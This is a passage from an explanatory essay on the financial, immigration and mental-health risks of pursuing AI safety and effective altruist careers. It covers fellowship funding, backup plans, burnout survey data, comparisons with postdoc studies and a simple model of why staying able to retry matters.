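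rmoehn still gained contacts and new skills from the attempt, had a software career to return to, and later coordinated applications for the same camp. One case cannot show how often independent researchers fail, and funding has changed since 2020. In autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month, the same amount rmoehn had budgeted, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

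Only people who get in receive that support. Kidd says that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable, and that independent research is a worse option for them. MATS found that alumni who ended up without work often had limited backup plans, which supports 80,000 Hours' advice to make a backup plan before taking the risk.

Independent research can also do harm indirectly if people who trained to make AI safer use their skills to make it more powerful. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. MATS has reported that one of its alumni joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first major stage of building a model. Some jobs at AI companies clearly speed up development, though not all do.

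### Unusual paths

Someone can also take a risk by becoming the field's only expert in a subject. An interviewee in 80,000 Hours' anonymous series gives the example of the first great anthropologist in effective altruism. Anthropology may never matter to the movement's goals, but if it does, everyone will need that person. A pioneer can also make a path look reasonable to others, as Dylan Matthews and Kelsey Piper did by becoming journalists at Future Perfect, Vox's section on effective altruist topics.

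Todd suggests space governance, a subject almost nobody works on. If AI makes it possible to send probes to other stars much sooner than expected, whoever launches first might claim most of the resources in space. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a specialist institute could prepare for this, so governments would have experts to consult.

Such a bet succeeds only if the subject turns out to matter and decision-makers listen. People may have ignored the subject for good reason, so a shortage of experts is not evidence of either. A lone expert can also do harm, since nobody else knows enough to catch their mistakes.

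Jess Whittlestone took a less risky route. According to Todd, she wanted to stay in philosophy but doubted she could do much good there. She explored policy and nonprofits, worked at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral research to public policy, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. She eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She gained useful experience along the way, so her career did not depend on one subject. Todd chose her as a success story, so her career is weak evidence of how often this route succeeds.

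Leaving university early is riskier than spending two years on an unusual path after graduating. Law and business schools normally require a first degree, so a student who drops out may lose the chance to start over there if the risk doesn't work out. A leave of absence avoids most of this problem, as it did for Bill Gates. Students can also often try AI safety work without leaving university. In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS scholars were studying for a degree, and the 2026 summer program ran from June to August.

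## Personal costs and burnout

Premise 5 also depends on failure doing little harm to the person who takes the risk. That is usually true for a student who spends a summer on a paid fellowship, but less true for someone who gives up a job with health insurance, supports a parent, or needs an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country.

### Who can afford to fail

In 80,000 Hours' anonymous interviews, one person says that effective altruism has too few working-class members, and that risky careers are frightening without money to fall back on. They argue that people do much better work when they have savings and health insurance, and that the movement loses some extremely talented people who cannot take the risk. They have also noticed that people who are fairly risk-neutral about their careers tend to do well. But many of these people may have started with more money, and those who failed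 and left are harder to notice.

Another interviewee thinks talented young people with good credentials are far too cautious. A decent programmer with a Harvard degree can probably find a well-paid job when they need one, even without $100,000 in the bank. The interviewee adds that people from poorer backgrounds are often slow to realize how much more secure they have become, but makes exceptions for people who expect poor mental or physical health or have a family to support.

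The two interviewees mostly have different people in mind. The hard case is a graduate with an excellent degree, no savings and parents who cannot help. This person will probably earn a good salary eventually, but still has to pay rent while looking for work. Bill Gates did not have that problem because he had the support of an upper-middle-class family, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

A third interviewee recommends building emergency savings and mentions the common suggestion of six months' expenses. For someone who spends $5,000 a month, that is $30,000, which takes a year to save at $2,500 a month and five years at $500 a month. In Todd's fast scenario, AGI would arrive before the five years were up. The interviewee would also invest the savings rather than hold cash, to earn a higher return. That is risky for someone who depends on grants, because a market crash would shrink both their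 savings and what donors could give.

Immigration status can matter as much as money. A person whose visa depends on an employer may have to leave the country if the job ends, and often cannot switch to independent research. In *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, Lo, Park and colleagues (2024) surveyed 117 postdocs in Massachusetts, 53% of whom held work visas. The postdocs' mental health did not differ significantly by immigration status, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

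Even a sensible backup plan can fail. One anonymous survey respondent described leaving a career working with children after becoming involved in effective altruism in 2020. If things went badly, they planned to rely on family support or return to their old career, which assumed they would still be healthy enough to go back. After several unhappy and unproductive years, the family support was not available and they could no longer do their old work as well.

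These differences also affect who stays in a field. CAPS's *All is not well with Canada's postdoctoral scholars* warns that insecure early careers filter out qualified researchers who have fewer resources. If the same happens in AI safety, the field will select people partly for their savings and lose some of its best candidates.

### Who bears the loss

Another objection is that it is unfair for someone who attempts a risky safety project to lose income, savings and perhaps their health if it fails, when most of the benefit of success would go to other people. A successful startup founder keeps part of the gains, but an independent researcher who makes an important discovery may get little more than another grant. People are free to make that sacrifice, but organizations that encourage it have some responsibility for what happens to them afterward.

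Funders can take on part of the risk through longer grants, severance pay and support after a failure. They can bear it more easily because they can spread it over many projects, and a few months' pay matters far less to them than to someone without an income.

Such support leaves money for fewer grants. Suppose a funder gives 12-month grants, 90% of the projects fail, and everyone whose project fails gets three more months' pay. The average grant then costs 14.7 months' pay instead of 12, so the same budget supports about 82 people instead of 100. Those 82 would each have to do about 23% more good to make up the difference, which might happen if the offer attracts better applicants who could not otherwise take the risk. Severance could also make it easier for people to admit that a project isn't working, whereas a longer grant might keep a weak project going.

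### The 2026 survey

In 2026, Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools, surveyed people about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and the interviewer, Rodriguez (2026), gives the overall number as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

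| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Had imposter syndrome, a fear of not being good enough for one's role | 60% |
| Had experienced burnout | 59% |
| Felt guilt | 56% |
| Felt anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Said the challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The median respondent selected six challenges from a list, but Greenberg says very few had what might count as a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. "Burnout" could mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% probably includes many people who were tired and discouraged but still working.

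Clearer Thinking invited anyone who worked, or used to work, on problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health, so the burnout rate in AI safety alone could be higher or lower. The invitation mentioned the survey's topic, which may have attracted people who were struggling, but people who had left their field exhausted were less likely to see an invitation on the EA Forum. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the burnout figure.

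The survey is still good evidence that these problems are common enough to plan for. It doesn't show how much work people lose to them, because respondents judged their own effectiveness.

### Moral stakes or insecure work

One explanation for the strain is that the work seems so important. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, told Rodriguez about clients who live in a constant, low-level state of emergency. Over time this can lead to burnout, often through a cycle of working as hard as possible and then collapsing. One survey respondent wrote that no amount of work feels like enough when the need is practically unlimited. But Rodriguez reports that some respondents became less anxious once they started doing concrete work.

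Bene, a commenter on the EA Forum, suspects that much of the burnout comes from long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects, which are also common in early academic careers. Bene adds that people in AI safety may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering.

Bene argues that much of the money in AI safety pays for temporary positions, in response to a claim that the field is well funded and therefore lacks academia's job insecurity. Organizers of AI safety training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. By a 2025 estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The figures aren't directly comparable, since many fellowships are short or part-time and the estimate of workers is probably too low. Still, many newcomers must apply for their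 next position every few months, while postdocs usually have funding for a year or more.

Bene supported the comparison with figures that a chatbot had collected, and some of them had the wrong source. The comment attributes rates of 39.3% for anxiety symptoms and 26.5% for depressive symptoms to an international survey of 7,600 postdocs, but they come from Lo and colleagues' survey of 117 postdocs in Massachusetts.

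The larger survey, by Nature, found that 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. But Nature surveyed volunteers in June and July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its question was also narrower than Clearer Thinking's, which included people who had only considered cutting back.

Bene's other figures, 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety, match those in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* by Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021). The depression estimate covers 23,469 PhD students in 16 studies, but the comment mentions the sample for anxiety, which is 15,626 students in nine studies. Satinsky and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do.

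A larger and more recent analysis supports the general point about academia. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined data from studies of 138,446 people, almost all of them PhD students. About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression, two to three times the rate among people of similar age in the general population. About 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety, three to five times the rate in the same comparison group. Most of the studies relied on volunteers, and those that used random samples or surveyed everyone in a group tended to find lower rates.

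Early academic careers therefore seem to be hard on people even when their work doesn't bear on humanity's survival. But we can't infer from this what causes distress in AI safety. The measures also differ, since people can choose "anxiety or worry" from a list with much milder symptoms than they would need to reach the threshold on a screening questionnaire. Greenberg found very few probable clinical disorders, so the people in that survey may even have been healthier than early-career academics.

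A better test would compare people who do similar AI safety work, some in permanent jobs and some on short grants. The two groups should struggle about equally if the moral stakes cause most of the strain, but those on short grants should struggle much more if job insecurity does.

### Burnout at the Generator Residency

A participant's account of the Generator Residency suggests that the causes can combine. The residency took place in summer 2026 at Constellation, a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area where many AI safety organizations have staff. The participant reported seeing a fair amount of burnout there. A fellow resident had arrived with good connections in the field and felt fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. That resident soon burned out, moved back toward a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing.

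Workload alone did not seem to explain this. The resident already found it hard to separate work from personal life, and people in the area talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at social events. A senior program manager suggested that people in the field can burn out without working especially long hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping. Several residents also had ordinary problems with senior colleagues, such as unclear expectations and poor communication.

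This is one person's account, and it doesn't include how many residents burned out. The writer also accepts that the program may be unusually intense. Still, the account suggests that savings can't protect against everything people risk by leaving the field. When someone's job, housemates and friends all belong to the same small community, leaving can also mean losing much of their social life.

Lo and colleagues' results also suggest that being able to switch off from work matters for mental health. Postdocs with more control over the boundary between work and personal life felt their lives were better balanced. Each extra point on a five-point scale of life balance went with 69% lower odds of depressive symptoms and 45% lower odds of anxiety symptoms. Some of this association could run the other way, since depression can make any life feel out of balance.

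### Why burnout matters for impact

Someone who cares only about impact still has reason to avoid burnout, because long shots work best for people who can try again. In a hypothetical example, a person can make up to five attempts at an ambitious project, each with a 10% chance of success, stopping after the first success. The table shows what happens if each failure might end the person's career.

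| Chance that a failure ends the career | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 | 41% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 34% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 24% |

The chance of success is 10% multiplied by the average number of attempts, so anything that removes later attempts reduces the person's expected impact, even if it doesn't harm the current project.

The same model can be used to estimate how much overwork would have to improve a person's odds to be worthwhile. Suppose that working to exhaustion raises the chance that a failure ends the career from 10% to 30%. To keep the overall chance of success at 34%, it would also have to raise each attempt's chance of success from 10% to about 15%. Few people can expect a few extra hours of work a day to increase their chance of success by half. Overwork may also do more harm than the model implies, because people often learn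 from early failures and the model gives later attempts no better odds.

Greenberg set similar conditions in Clearer Thinking's *Ambition and expected value at extremes* (2022), a podcast conversation with Habiba Islam, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Greenberg was comfortable with using expected value for major career choices if people had several chances, a failure would not ruin their lives, and the probability of success was reasonable, for example at least 1%. Greenberg hesitated to recommend maximizing expected value when those conditions were not met.

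### Limiting the personal downside

In response to these concerns, 80,000 Hours advises people to first protect their finances, health and important relationships, partly so that they can "stay in the game" long enough to succeed. It suggests that anyone who still feels uneasy after doing this should look for a risk they have missed.

Greenberg suggests that people who need to follow AI news choose a few trusted sources and stop checking everything else. They could also replace activities that don't restore them, such as scrolling through social media, with ones that do, such as walking or calling a friend. Greenberg also suggests trying motives other than guilt, starting with small tasks. The advice is plausible, but the survey did not test whether it prevents burnout, and Greenberg was promoting a new self-help book at the time.

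The person who left a career with children wished that organizers had suggested trying effective altruist projects without dropping anything else at first. People who do this keep their salary, insurance and old career while they find out whether the new work suits them. Trying projects this way is harder for people who already spend their evenings caring for someone, and some visas restrict outside work.

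The people most at risk may be the least able to use this advice. 80,000 Hours recognizes that someone in constant danger of missing their rent faces a serious downside, but telling them to save does not raise their income. They would benefit more from grants that cover living costs, insurance and a period of job hunting, which only funders and employers can provide.

Other people could follow the advice but find it hard to accept. Greenberg observes that guilt often gets people to work, at least for a time, so they are afraid to give it up. Someone who rests only to be more productive may also feel guilty whenever rest doesn't seem to help. One of 80,000 Hours' interviewees, who thinks most people are too cautious, worries that advice to take more risks could make some of the most talented people anxious.

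Rethink Wellbeing runs free peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioral therapy, but it recruits participants mainly through effective altruist forums, chat groups and organizations it already knows. Someone who has burned out and withdrawn from the community may never hear of the support groups.
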